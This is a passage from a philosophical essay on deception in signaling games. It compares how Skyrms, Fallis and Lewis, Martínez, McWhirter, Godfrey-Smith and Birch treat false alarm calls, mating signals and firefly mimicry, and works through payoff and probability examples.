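Some overconfidence is harmless on this measure. If the sender had stopped at q = 1/8, the receiver that assigns 0.95 would still gain 0.17 bits per call, and its average turns negative only when q exceeds about 0.14. Even when the receiver loses accuracy, this need not reduce its payoff. At a posterior of exactly 1/3, fleeing and staying have the same expected payoff, so the receiver that is wrong by almost two bits does no worse than a calibrated one. Martínez notes that Skyrms's test and the accuracy rules both leave out payoffs, and suggests that distorting the stakes may matter more to a receiver than distorting the probabilities.

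### Universal deception

Immanuel Kant argued that a maxim of lying whenever it is to one's advantage would defeat itself if everyone followed it. Skyrms claimed, however, that all signals are deceptive in some equilibria. Godfrey-Smith quotes his phrase "universal deception at equilibrium" in connection with System 1.1. Strictly, System 1.1 does not meet even Skyrms's own test for universal deception, because M2 reveals exactly which type the female is. Fallis and Lewis trace the claim that all signals are deceptive to a modified version of the game, in which every signal rules out some states and thereby raises the probability of states that do not obtain.

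A game of this kind is easy to construct. It has four equally likely states in two pairs, and the players disagree within each pair as they do about Terrestrial and Amphibious females. The sender has one signal for each pair, and the receiver answers with the act that is safe for that pair. Every signal raises the probability of a false state from 1/4 to 1/2, the sender always gets 10 instead of 2, and the receiver always gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition, the sender deceives in every state, and the deception is stable because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

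But every signal in this game also raises the probability of the true state from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of one bit. No signal can mislead a calibrated receiver, in the plain sense of lowering the probability of the true state, in every state in which the sender sends it. The posteriors of those states add up to 1, so if the signal had lowered the probability of each, their priors would have added up to more than 1, which is impossible. Misleading the receiver in all of those states therefore requires a receiver that misreads the signals, for example one that mistakes two signals for each other. Skyrms's claim was about equilibrium, where the receiver acts as if it knew the sender's strategy.

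This only partly vindicates Kant, because lying whenever it is beneficial need not mean always lying. In the alarm-call game, following the maxim means q = 1, and the maxim does defeat itself there because the call no longer carries information and the receiver stays put. In System 1.2, however, females still mislead males some of the time, and no male could do better by changing his response.

Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, had already replied that the signals in Skyrms's games only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been. Because they don't mislead her, he argued, Kant would not have counted them as deception. Godfrey-Smith makes a related objection to Skyrms calling M1 a "half-truth". M1 amounts to "I am Terrestrial or Amphibious", which is true, just less specific than what the female could have said.

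Fallis does accept that universal deception is possible, as Skyrms claims, if deceiving someone includes preventing her from becoming better informed. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count this as deception in a well-known analysis. In his later paper with Lewis, Fallis sides with those who call it keeping someone in the dark instead, and the two apply this description even to a firefly whose victims have adapted to its mimicry. The narrower use of "deception" seems preferable. A seller who doesn't reveal the lowest price she would accept also profits from the buyer's ignorance, but few buyers would say she had deceived them.

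### Martínez's objection: codes instead of signals

A better test than Skyrms's would still judge signals one at a time. Martínez objects to using such judgments to decide who is exploiting whom. He describes the sender and receiver as joint managers of a communication channel. Both care about the code they build together, by which he means the probability of each act in each state. Signals are only a means to this code, and he argues that a signal can look exploitative even when the code as a whole is fair to both players.

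His argument uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect transmission. A distortion measure gives the cost of turning a certain input into a certain output. The theory then gives the lowest rate, in bits, at which a channel can keep the average distortion below a chosen level. In a signaling game the inputs are states, the outputs are acts, and the payoffs supply the distortion:

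distortion = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

In Game 1, a payoff of 10 becomes a distortion of 0, 8 becomes 0.2, 2 becomes 0.8 and 0 becomes 1. The rate is the mutual information between states and acts, which measures how much the receiver's acts depend on the state. In a game of common interest with three equally likely states and one right act for each, zero distortion requires a rate of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Without communication, the receiver can always choose the same act, for an average distortion of 2/3.

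When interests diverge, each player has a separate distortion to keep low, and the rate they need depends on how low each distortion must be. Some combinations of distortions are unattainable however high the rate. The best attainable combinations in Game 1 lie on a straight line, along which neither player can improve without making the other worse off. System 1.1 is at one end, with an average distortion of 0 for the female and 0.133 for the male. The other end is an equilibrium in which Terrestrial females have their own signal, and Amphibious and Purely Aquatic females share one. The male goes to dry land after the first signal and to the water after the second, so his average distortion is 0 and the female's is 0.533.

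Both ends require the same rate, 0.92 bits. Martínez infers that the male in System 1.1 gets as much information as he would need for a perfect result. His problem, if he has one, is that this information separates the Purely Aquatic females from the rest, when he would gain more by having the Terrestrial ones separated. Martínez also points out that the two ends are symmetrical, so if the sender manipulates the receiver at one, the receiver manipulates the sender at the other by withholding the act she wants.

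His main example is the midpoint of the line, where the distortions are 0.267 and 0.067. Each player gives up half the difference between its best end and its worst. Martínez presents a code that achieves this:

| State | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Amphibious | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Purely Aquatic | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the female has one signal for each place and the male goes to the place signaled. After the beach signal, his posterior is (0.7, 0.3, 0). An Amphibious female who sends it lowers the probability he assigns to her true type from 0.333 to 0.3, gets 10 instead of 2, and reduces the male's payoff by 2. The signal meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception and is also misleading by the logarithmic and Brier rules. Yet it belongs to a code that a neutral designer might have chosen as a fair compromise. Martínez doesn't dispute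 that the signal is deceptive in Skyrms's sense, but he finds it awkward to say that the sender is manipulating anyone. He also classes the water signal as deceptive, which seems to be a mistake. Water is the male's best choice with both types that send this signal, so by Skyrms's baseline the signal neither benefits the female nor harms the male.

### What a defender of signal-level verdicts can answer

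The compromise doesn't require a misleading signal. The beach signal misleads because Terrestrial females send it more than twice as often as Amphibious ones, but the average payoffs don't depend on that imbalance. Davis's *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'* describes a simpler family of strategies along the same line, in which Terrestrial and Amphibious females reveal their type with some probability and otherwise send a signal that covers both.

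If that probability is one half and Purely Aquatic females have their own signal, the average payoffs are 7.3 for the female and 9.3 for the male, exactly as in Martínez's code. The covering signal moves the male's probabilities to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as in the three-cups example, and every other signal reveals her type. No signal lowers the probability he assigns to her true type. Changing the probability from one half yields every other point on the line in the same way. Skyrms's test still classifies the covering signal as deceptive, so Martínez's objection is strong against that test, but it is much weaker against a test based on the true state.

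A code also leaves out what the receiver knows when he acts, which matters to the charge of deception. Martínez mentions that one can split any code into signals and responses in more than one way. His midpoint code could also arise if every type had its own signal and the male, knowing which female he faced, still went to the beach with 70 percent of the Terrestrial ones and 30 percent of the Amphibious ones as a concession. In Martínez's version he makes the same concession because he does not know her type, and with an Amphibious female the signal has moved him further from the truth. The acts and payoffs are the same in both versions, but only the male who does not know her type has grounds for complaint.

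Systems 1.1 and 1.2 illustrate the same point, since they share a code but only System 1.2 contains signals that mislead. This difference would start to affect payoffs if the male used what he had learned for another decision, such as where to look for the female the next day.

Martínez could reply that the knowing concession is unrealistic, because a male who knew her type would do better to go where he pleased. But his own midpoint is no more stable, since, as he says, no equilibrium reaches any point between the two ends of the line. The midpoint is fair in the way an agreement between the players is fair, and parties to an agreement can reasonably care whether they gave way knowingly.

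An arrangement can also be fair overall and still deceive the receiver in a particular state. The receiver in the alarm-call game does better by heeding the calls than by ignoring them, but the false calls are just as misleading. Martínez is right that a misleading signal is not enough to show that one player exploits the other. Showing exploitation requires comparing what both players get from the whole arrangement with what they could have got from another. Whether a signal misled the receiver in a given state is a separate question that cannot be answered from the code.

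Davis applies the objection to an imagined public health agency that, during a mask shortage, advises the public not to buy masks so that enough will be left for doctors. Considered purely as a code from states to acts, the advice could be the best available. Davis still distinguishes signals designed to reflect the world from signals designed to control what other people do. The difference lies in how the signals came to have their form, which neither the code nor the posteriors show. One reader of his essay objected, more practically, that the agency would lose credibility and therefore some influence over how people respond to its next announcement. The distortion measures omit that loss because they average over a fixed code.

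## Single misleading acts: error, accident and the deviant sender

Three monkeys in the alarm-call game each give one false call. The first mistook a shadow for a predator. The second called by chance, with no purpose, and then ate the food the others left behind. The third saw that the ground was clear, called to get the food, and never did so again. If they belong to a population that calls falsely on one predator-free occasion in eight, and the receiver cannot tell the three apart, each call misleads the receiver to the same degree, raises the caller's payoff by 3 and lowers the receiver's by 5.

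On the traditional definition, only the trick is deception, because only its caller meant to mislead. Skyrms's test for misinformation and his payoff conditions treat the three calls alike. Only the word "systematically" in his definition could distinguish them.

"Systematic" might refer to the caller's own record. The trick is then not deceptive, because the monkey used it only once, but the mistaken call may be, because a monkey with poor eyesight may take shadows for predators every evening. This is nearly the opposite of how we would ordinarily judge the two calls. The word might instead refer to the population. Artiga and Paternotte mention a looser kind of definition, which requires only that a case belong to a pattern of situations where the sender regularly gains and the receiver regularly loses. If other monkeys profit from false calls, the trick fits such a pattern, but so do the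 mistake and the chance call. Finally, a call might be systematic if the monkey would give it again in the same situation. That includes the trick and excludes the chance call, but it also includes the mistake, since the monkey would presumably misread the same shadow again. Artiga and Paternotte conclude that requiring systematic benefits and costs rules out one-shot deception.

### Benefit and accident in Game 2

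Fallis and Lewis leave out "systematically" when they restate Skyrms's view. On their version, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading it. They add that it must be no accident that the signal misleads, which the benefit is supposed to guarantee through reinforcement. They use Game 2 below, in which the two states are equally likely, to argue that a benefit measured against Skyrms's baseline does not guarantee this.

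| State | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | sender 12, receiver 10 | sender 0, receiver 0 | sender 12, receiver 6 |
| S2 | sender 4, receiver 0 | sender 0, receiver 10 | sender 12, receiver 6 |

In the strategy profile they call System 2.1, the sender sends three signals with these probabilities:

| State | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| S2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

After M1, the posterior probability of S1 is 2/3, and the receiver does best with A1, which has an average payoff of 6.7 for it. M2 reveals S2, so the receiver chooses A2. M3 is equally common in both states, so it doesn't change their probabilities, and the receiver chooses A3, which has a payoff of 6 for it in either state.

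When the sender sends M1 in S2, the probability of the true state falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The sender gets 4 and the receiver gets 0. A fully informed receiver would have chosen A2, which would have given the sender 0 and the receiver 10. The signal therefore meets the conditions on misinformation, benefit and expense in Skyrms's definition. Fallis and Lewis argue that it could still be an accident, and they look in three places for a cause that would rule out an accident.

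They begin with equilibrium behavior, which tends to persist. But System 2.1 is not an equilibrium, since the sender could get 12 in S2 by sending M3.

Next they compare the payoff of M1 in S2 with the payoffs of the other signals there. They use the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution that Skyrms also uses. In this model, the share p of a behavior changes at the rate

p × (payoff of the behavior − average payoff)

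The average payoff in S2 is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12, or 4.5. The share of M1 therefore changes at a rate of 3/8 × (4 − 4.5), or about −0.19, so M1 becomes rarer. Skyrms's baseline explains why the sender prefers M1 to M2, which brings the informed response and a payoff of 0, but not why she ever sends M1 when M3 yields 12 and misleads no one.

The comparison with the average also depends on what else the sender does in S2. Suppose she sends M3 only one time in eight in each state. The rest of the time, she sends M1 in S1, and M1 or M2 equally often in S2. The posterior after M1 is still 2/3, the receiver responds to each signal as before, and M1 in S2 still gives her a payoff of 4. But her average payoff in S2 is now only 3.25, so M1 becomes more common, at least until M3 has spread enough to raise the average above 4. A signal can therefore pass this test in one profile and fail it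 in another, even if it has the same effect on the receiver in both.

The expected payoff of the full strategy, which is 8.25 in System 2.1, might still explain the misleading signal. A sender that always revealed the state would get 6 on average, and one that always sent the same signal would get 12, because the receiver would always choose A3. A sender that used to reveal the state therefore gains by adopting System 2.1, and its use of M1 in S2 could be deception. A sender that used to reveal nothing loses by the change, so its payoff cannot explain why it now misleads the receiver, and the same signal could be a mere mistake.

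It is doubtful that simple animals learn at the level of full strategies. Skyrms remarks that a model that reinforces complete strategies builds in part of what the learners would otherwise have to learn, and he prefers to apply reinforcement to single choices. For a monkey, then, the payoff of a signal in a given state seems more relevant than the payoff of a full strategy.

Fallis and Lewis admit that Game 2 is a single counterexample and that Skyrms's baseline may give the right result in most cases. They also describe a case, Game 3, where the baseline is too strict. Females of three types would each get 10 if the male knew their type, but they have only two signals. Terrestrial females send one, and Amphibious and Purely Aquatic females share the other. An Amphibious female gets 2 by sending the shared signal and 5 by claiming to be Terrestrial, so the false claim spreads. When Amphibious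 females make the false claim two times in seven, it gives them 5 against an average of 2.9, and it lowers the probability of the female's true type from 1/3 to 2/9. Fallis and Lewis class this as deception, but by Skyrms's baseline the female doesn't benefit, because a fully informed male would have given her 10.

False alarms at q = 1/8 pass the test on payoffs within a state, because when no predator is near, a call yields a payoff of 3 and the average payoff is 3/8. But the payoff is the same whatever made the monkey call. Selection could even favor monkeys that mistake shadows for predators, if poor eyesight brings them enough food. Their false calls would then persist because they mislead, so by the standard of Fallis and Lewis it would be no accident that they mislead, even though every caller was honestly mistaken and meant to warn the group.

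Chance calls raise a different difficulty. The benefit comes after the call, so it can explain why a monkey repeats the call but not why it first made it. Suppose that in Skyrms and Barrett's urn model, the urn for predator-free occasions holds 7 balls for silence and 1 for calling, and that each success adds 3 balls for calling. The first false call has a probability of 1/8, before any food has reinforced calling. The probability rises to 4/11 after one success and 10/17 after three. An accident becomes a habit somewhere in this sequence, but the model does not specify when the calls start to be deceptive.

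Accident is also a problem for one of Fallis and Lewis's own examples. They class the misleading signals in System 1.2, the mixed profile in the mating game, as deception partly because the profile is an equilibrium in which females always get their highest payoff. Yet females get the same payoffs in System 1.1, where no signal misleads in the plain sense. One might therefore object that the players arrive at an equilibrium with misleading signals by accident. Fallis and Lewis reply that many of the game's equilibria contain such signals. That makes misleading signals unsurprising, but it doesn't show that anything favors them over harmless ones. Females profit because males don't know their exact type, and a vague signal hides the type just as well.

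### One sender compared with the population

McWhirter replaces the requirement that a signal mislead with a requirement that the sender misuse it. He imagines a receiver that knows how senders use a signal on average but not how any particular sender uses it. As Fallis and Lewis present the definition, sender G misuses signal M in state s if

P(s | M from G) > P(s | M from the population)

and if some false state is less probable given M from G than given M from the population. The part about the false state follows from the inequality, because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. A receiver that relies on the average therefore gives the true state less probability than it would if it knew G's habits. For deception, McWhirter also keeps Skyrms's conditions that the sender gain and the receiver lose.

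Suppose the population calls falsely at q = 1/8, while one deviant calls on every occasion. The probability that no predator is near is 4/5 given a call from the deviant and 1/3 given a call from an average sender. The deviant therefore misuses the call whenever no predator is near. She gains 3 from such a call and the receiver loses 5, so the call is deceptive. Her true calls are not misuse, because the probability that a predator is near is only 1/5 given her call, compared with 2/3 given an average sender's.

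This definition distinguishes two populations that a receiver cannot tell apart. If one sender in eight always calls and the rest are honest, the constant callers misuse the call, but if every sender has q = 1/8, nobody does. Artiga and Paternotte quote McWhirter's explanation that receivers in a uniform population "have learned to react to how the senders in the population use each message".

Fallis and Lewis reply that deception does not require misuse. If every female follows the strategy in System 1.2, none of them deviates from the average, but some of their signals still lower the probability of the true state and benefit the sender. A receiver that knows the pattern can still be misled, just as a poker player can be misled by a known bluffer. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* quotes an executive from the book *Moral Mazes* on the same point: "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really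 a lie?" A hearer can know how often people lie without knowing which statements are lies.

The comparison also creates a sharp boundary at the average. In a population with an average q of 0.125, a monkey that calls falsely on 13 percent of predator-free occasions misuses the call each time, while one that does so on 12 percent never misuses it, even if all her false calls are deliberate thefts.

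Misuse is also not sufficient for deception. Fallis and Lewis describe a population whose signal M1 moves the probabilities of three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). One sender always sends M1 in S1 and S2 and never in S3. When she sends it in S1, the probability of S1 is 1/2 given her habits and 2/5 given the population average, so she misuses the signal. But M1 has raised the receiver's probability for the true state from 1/3 to 2/5, and she differs from the other senders only in being more reliable. Even if she benefits from sending the signal, calling it deception would be odd. Fallis and Lewis add that McWhirter adopted Skyrms's baseline for benefit, so his definition has the same trouble with accidents as Skyrms's.

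In his dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter claims that his definition allows universal deception in equilibrium, contrary to Kant. This is compatible with there being no misuse in a uniform population, because senders can differ in their habits. Suppose there are two equally likely states, S1 and S2. In each state, a safe act gives the sender 10 and the receiver 8, while the act that a fully informed receiver would choose gives the sender 2 and the receiver 10. That act gives the receiver nothing in the other state. Half the senders send M1 in S1 and M2 in S2, and the other half do the reverse. A receiver that cannot tell the senders apart learns nothing from either signal and always chooses the safe act.

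Every signal in this population counts as misuse, because the probability of the true state is 1 given the sender's own habits but 1/2 given the population's average habits. Measured against Skyrms's baseline, every sender also gains and every receiver loses, and no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The definition therefore classes every signal as deceptive, but none of them changes the receiver's probabilities, so this kind of universal deception is a weak objection to Kant.

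Artiga and Paternotte object to McWhirter's definition of deception on historical grounds. They imagine a sudden mutation that makes a fraction of a population misuse an existing signal. By McWhirter's definition, the mutants deceive from the first time they profit from the misuse. Artiga and Paternotte regard the misuse as a collective error, because it has not spread through its effect on receivers. McWhirter's definition depends only on how senders use the signal at one time, not on what caused them to use it that way.

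Suppose one sender in eight has just mutated into a constant caller. The calls and payoffs are the same as in a population where constant callers have spread over many generations because of the food they win. Artiga and Paternotte would class only the calls in the older population as deception. A defender of McWhirter could reply that the mutants' gains will favor constant calling in future. Artiga and Paternotte answer that this makes his account forward-looking, whereas unintended deception depends on the past. Their answer fits the idea that deception is no accident, but it also means a receiver cannot tell from its own losses whether a caller has deceived it.

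### Uses that would undermine the signal

Godfrey-Smith analyzes deception in terms of the stability of signaling. In a case he takes from Skyrms, a male vervet monkey gives false alarm calls to interfere with the arrival of a rival male. The alarm call exists for a definite reason, and the response to it can be exploited. He calls a use of a signal "maintaining" if it helps stabilize the arrangement, and deceptive if it would undermine the arrangement by becoming more common.

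Fallis and Lewis test whether a signal's use in a given state is non-maintaining by supposing that the sender sends it more often in that state. The use is non-maintaining if the receiver would at some point do better with a different response. False alarms meet this condition, because receivers do better to stay put once q passes 1/2. True alarms don't, because more of them only give receivers more reason to flee.

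The test thus separates true alarms from false ones. But it doesn't distinguish between the three monkeys, because mistaken and chance calls would undermine the signal just as calls made to steal would.

Fallis and Lewis conclude that being non-maintaining is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. When an Amphibious female in System 1.2 claims to be Terrestrial, the signal misleads the male. Yet even if every Amphibious female always made this claim, he would still do best to go to the beach, so the use is maintaining. When an Amphibious female truthfully signals her type, the signal informs the male. But if Amphibious females did this more than eight times in nine, he would do better to go to the water, as he would with no signal, so the truthful signal is non-maintaining.

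Godfrey-Smith could correctly say that too much honesty would undermine System 1.2, because the females benefit from the males' uncertainty. But this suggests that his distinction sorts uses by their effect on stability, and some stable arrangements depend on signals that mislead.

Martínez proposed another version of the test, in which the use of a signal in a given state is non-maintaining if the receiver would respond the same way to all signals once the sender always sent that signal in that state. Fallis and Lewis object that such a receiver might act the same way every time because it no longer receives any other signal, which would not show that it ignores signals.

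The result also depends on how finely one describes the state. In the version of the alarm-call game with food in reach on 8 of the 32 predator-free occasions, the sender makes 3 false calls near food and 1 elsewhere. If it called on all 8 occasions near food, receivers would hear 17 calls, 8 of them true. Fleeing would still be their best response, because 8/17 is above 1/3, so by this test the profitable false calls are maintaining. If the sender instead called on all 24 occasions without food, receivers would hear 35 calls, only 8 of them true, and they would do better to stay. The test therefore classes the useless false alarm as deceptive and the profitable ones as harmless, because food is in reach too rarely for false calls near it to ruin the signal.

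### A trick used only once

The monkey that uses a trick only once is the hardest of the three cases for these accounts, because reinforcement can explain why a behavior persists, and this one does not. Fallis and Lewis could point out that the trick would have spread under selection, since it had a higher payoff than silence, but the same is true of the chance call. The monkey's plan explains why the trick was no accident, but the signaling game does not include plans. Fallis and Lewis accept that the framework may miss cases in which people deceive intentionally without benefiting. They expect such cases to be rare, because people usually intend to mislead others to gain something.

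On McWhirter's account, whether a false alarm call is misuse depends on the caller's other calls and on the population. If a caller has made 8 true calls and told one lie, the probability that there is no predator when she calls is 1/9. This is below the population's probability of 1/3, so her lie is not misuse. The same lie would be misuse in a population of perfectly honest callers. If a stranger makes one false call and leaves, all of her calls are false, so she misuses the call in any population that sometimes calls truly. Her call is misuse even if she mistook a shadow for a predator.

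Godfrey-Smith has an advantage here because his distinction concerns what would happen if such uses became more common, a question that has an answer even if a use never recurs. But the answer depends on what counts as the same kind of use. More false alarms would undermine the signal, while more tricks that need a rare combination of food, light and a distracted rival might not.

None of these accounts distinguishes the trick from a mistake with the same effects and the same place in the pattern. To tell them apart, we have to look at what caused the call. Under the traditional definition, that cause is the caller's intention. Artiga and Paternotte appeal more broadly to function, which can come from an intention or from natural selection.

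Patterns still matter as evidence of the cause. Artiga and Paternotte retell the primatologist Frans de Waal's account of Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie. Afterwards Yeroen limped only when Nikkie was around. The repeated coincidence makes the limp look like a trick. If Yeroen had limped only once, to mislead Nikkie, an observer would have had little reason to suspect anything but a sore hand.

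## Fixed meaning as a way to judge single signals false

Suppose the monkeys' alarm call means that a predator is near. Then the mistaken call, the chance call and the trick were all false, because no predator was near on any of the three occasions. An observer can tell this by knowing only what the call means and whether a predator was near. The meaning belongs to the signal type, but whether a call is true depends on the occasion, so a single call can be false whatever its caller does on other days.

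Whether a call is false also doesn't depend on how receivers respond, or on whether any other monkey hears it. The more often monkeys call falsely, the less each false call misleads a calibrated receiver, but all of these calls are equally false as long as the call keeps its meaning.

A theory of content has to derive this meaning from how the players use the signal, but there is no agreed way to do this. In *The Content of Animal Signals*, Stegmann (2018) writes that the nature of this content is not well understood, and that some researchers of animal communication would rather stop talking about information altogether.

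### Why the posterior cannot supply the meaning

Skyrms defines a signal's content by the posterior probabilities of the states given the signal, so the signal's content is that the true state is one of those it does not rule out. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that no signal could then be false. A signal m has the content that state s does not obtain only if P(s | m) = 0, which means the sender never sends m in s. But for a token of m to be false, the sender must send it in s, which makes P(s | m) greater than 0.

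On this view, if a monkey sometimes gives false alarms, its alarm call means nothing, because the call rules out neither state. At best it means something like "predator, or I want your food", which is true every time. Skyrms and Barrett point out that by the same reasoning, nothing people say in conversation would be false.

One could relax the rule and let a signal mean whatever it makes at least 95 percent probable. Birch, following the philosopher Fred Dretske, rejects this because a signal could then mean A and mean B without meaning "A and B". For instance, A and B could each have a posterior probability of 0.96 while their conjunction had one of 0.92. Birch also doubts that false signals are malfunctions, since a sender that benefits from one may be working properly.

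### The nearest separating equilibrium

Birch instead defines a signal's meaning by the information it would carry at a separating equilibrium, where the sender has a different signal for each state. If the population is already at such an equilibrium, the signal means the state it indicates there. If the game has separating equilibria but the population isn't at one, the equilibrium nearest to its current strategies determines the meaning. If the game has none, the meaning comes from the separating equilibrium that the smallest change in the game's parameters would create. The sender may currently send the signal in other states too, and a token sent in one of those states is false.

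He applies this to the Philip Sidney game, the biologist John Maynard Smith's model of begging. The sender is either needy or healthy, and loses c if it signals. A donor, related to the sender by degree r, loses d if it gives the sender water. The water is worth a to a needy sender and a smaller amount b to a healthy one. An equilibrium in which only needy senders signal, and the donor gives only to those who do, requires a ≥ c + rd ≥ b. If b − rd > c, the population may settle at a hybrid equilibrium, where all needy senders and some healthy ones signal and the donor gives water in response to only some signals.

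Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.5, d = 0.3, r = 1/2 and c = 0.3, and one sender in five is needy. In the hybrid equilibrium, half of the healthy senders signal, so only a third of the signals come from needy senders. Raising c from 0.3 to 0.35 is enough to create the equilibrium in which only needy senders signal. By Birch's rule, the signal therefore means "I am needy", so two-thirds of the signals in the hybrid equilibrium are false.

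The alarm-call game is less straightforward because it has no separating equilibrium. The sender wants the receiver to flee in both states. Removing the sender's gain from false alarms would create a separating equilibrium in which the sender calls only for predators. It would also create one in which the sender calls only when there is no predator, since the two signals are costless and interchangeable. The smallest change in parameters therefore does not settle what the call means. The sender's current behavior can settle it, because at q = 1/8 that behavior is much closer to calling only for predators, and the call then means "predator".

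### Usage where interests agree

Skyrms and Barrett take a signal's meaning from contexts in which the players' interests coincide. In their model, the sender observes a context as well as a state, and the receiver may not know the context. The common-interest contexts form an ordinary Lewis game, and a signal means whatever it indicates at or near equilibrium in that game. Other contexts don't affect its meaning, however common they are. For example, "Louis Vuitton" does not come to mean a plastic copy, even if sellers of copies use the name more often than anyone else.

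In the alarm-call game with food sometimes in reach, the sender gains nothing from a false alarm when there is no food to take. If we leave out the occasions with food but no predator, the sender calls 8 times for predators and once by mistake. This is close to a separating equilibrium in which the call means "predator", so the calls the sender gives to steal food are false.

Skyrms and Barrett accept that the rule applies only if there are contexts of common interest. They also consider villagers who have become slow to react even to honest cries of "wolf". Behavior in the common-interest contexts is then not at equilibrium, so they borrow Birch's idea of using the equilibrium it is close to.

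### The benefits that sustain a signal

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, derive content from the states in which using the signal benefits both players. Their baseline is each player's average payoff when the receiver makes its best choice without any signals. A state has no weight in the content of a signal m unless both players do better than their baselines when the sender sends m in that state. Otherwise,

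weight of s = P(s | m) × the smaller of the two players' gains

Dividing each weight by their sum gives a vector, and the signal says that one of the states with a non-zero entry obtains.

In their example, a quarter of males are of high quality. Mating is worth 2 to any male, but its worth to a female is 2 with a high-quality male and 0 with a low-quality one. If she refuses, each gets 1. A female with no information would refuse, so both baselines are 1. Displaying lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. At equilibrium, all high-quality males and a third of low-quality males display, and females accept half of the displaying males. A display by a high-quality male gives the female 1.5 on average, and the male also does better than his baseline. A display by a low-quality male gives her 0.5 on average. The vector is (1, 0), so the display means "high quality",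 and a low-quality male's display is false whether or not she accepts him.

For the alarm call, the baselines are 0 for the sender and −2 for the receiver. When a predator is near and the call makes the receiver flee, the sender gains 4 and the receiver gains 2. When none is near, the sender gains 3 but the receiver loses 3, so only the predator state has any weight. But Shea and colleagues assign content only at an equilibrium that selection maintains, and false calling at q = 1/8 is not part of one. Skyrms and Barrett think the vector can be informative away from equilibrium too. It can be calculated there, but the benefits in it no longer explain why the players' behavior is stable, and that explanation was the reason for calling them content.

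### The firefly's flash

Suppose a *Photinus* male at a spot in the forest has a 1/3 probability of finding a mate, 1/6 of finding a predatory *Photuris* female and 1/2 of finding neither. These numbers come from *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, which uses invented species. As long as only mates flash, a flash raises the male's probability for a mate to 1. The first predator to imitate the flash therefore misleads him by lowering his probability for a predator from 1/6 to 0.

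Suppose the males then adapt. After a flash, a calibrated male assigns a probability of 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. The flash has doubled both probabilities, so their ratio is still two to one. Approaching is still his best response if the benefit of mating is more than half as large as the harm of dying.

Once males have adapted, the predator's flash only rules out an empty spot, much as turning over the third cup ruled out one place for the ball. In their 2019 paper, Fallis and Lewis therefore concluded that the flash is then neither misleading nor deceptive. They admitted that the flash seems deceptive but said they had to accept this conclusion.

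An account of content avoids this conclusion. The male and the *Photinus* female have a common interest in finding each other, and between them the flash means "I am a *Photinus* female, ready to mate". The flash is therefore false when a predator sends it, no matter how well the male knows the odds. Skyrms and Barrett calculate that the vector of benefits gives the same meaning, because both parties gain from the male's approach only if the sender is a receptive *Photinus* female.

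Fallis and Lewis have since changed their verdict. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they start from the same puzzle, which is that the male learns something true, namely that he has met either a mate or a mimic. But they now hold that mimicry does mislead and deceive him, and they offer a new account of propositional content to explain how. They also argue that earlier accounts of deception and of content misclassify some signals. *Deception as mimicry* argues that deception can be regarded as an instance of mimicry. If so, a definition of deception that excludes the firefly gets a standard case wrong.

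### Lies that everyone expects

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* uses the adapted male to examine whether a lie is still a lie once its hearers have allowed for the chance of being lied to. The essay adopts Skyrms and Barrett's answer that it is, because a lie depends on a meaning that the players established in situations where they were trying to communicate, and expecting some lies doesn't remove that meaning.

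A reader's comment on the essay shows how well an expected lie can work. Suppose 49 percent of people are good and truthful, 49 percent are evil and truthful, and 2 percent are evil liars. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?", and he says yes. The probability that he is good rises from 49 percent to 49/51, or about 96 percent. If he is one of the liars, his lie has had the effect he wanted, even though you knew that some people lie.

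Whether his answer misleads you in the plain sense depends on how you describe the states. If the states are "good" and "evil", the probability of the true state, "evil", falls from 51 percent to 4 percent. If "evil liar" is a separate state, its probability rises from 2 percent to 4 percent, and the ratio of liars to good people stays the same, as with the fireflies. The content "I am good" is false on either description.

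Another comment describes a seeker whose goal is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help, and the rest want to send the seeker the wrong way. The goal is to the north, and a hostile witness says "south". If hostile witnesses always name the opposite direction, the seeker's probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and the seeker sets off away from the goal. The probability for north, the true state, also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3. The seeker is therefore better informed than before by the logarithmic rule, but the error by the Brier rule grows from 0.75 to 0.89. The statement is false on Skyrms and Barrett's account, because helpful witnesses say "south" only when the goal is to the south.

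Too much lying can still destroy the meaning, as it did in Skyrms and Barrett's simulations. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares a lie to a hole, which needs material around it.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts agree on the alarm call, given the adjustments above, and probably on the firefly. They disagree elsewhere, even about the same token.

| Signal and true state | Probability of the true state | Birch | Skyrms and Barrett | Shea and colleagues |
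|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial pooling: signal 2 in state 3 | 1/3 to 1 | false | true | true |
| Partial pooling: signal 1 in state 2 | 1/3 to 1/2 | false | true | false |
| System 1.2: M1 from an Amphibious female | 1/3 to 2/9 | false | no content | true |

The first two rows come from a game of common interest with three equally likely states and one right act for each. The sender sends signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3, it sends signal 2 with probability 0.01 and signal 3 with probability 0.99. After signal 1, the receiver chooses act 1 with probability 0.99 and act 2 with probability 0.01. After signal 2 or 3, it chooses act 3. This is a partial pooling equilibrium because one signal covers two states.

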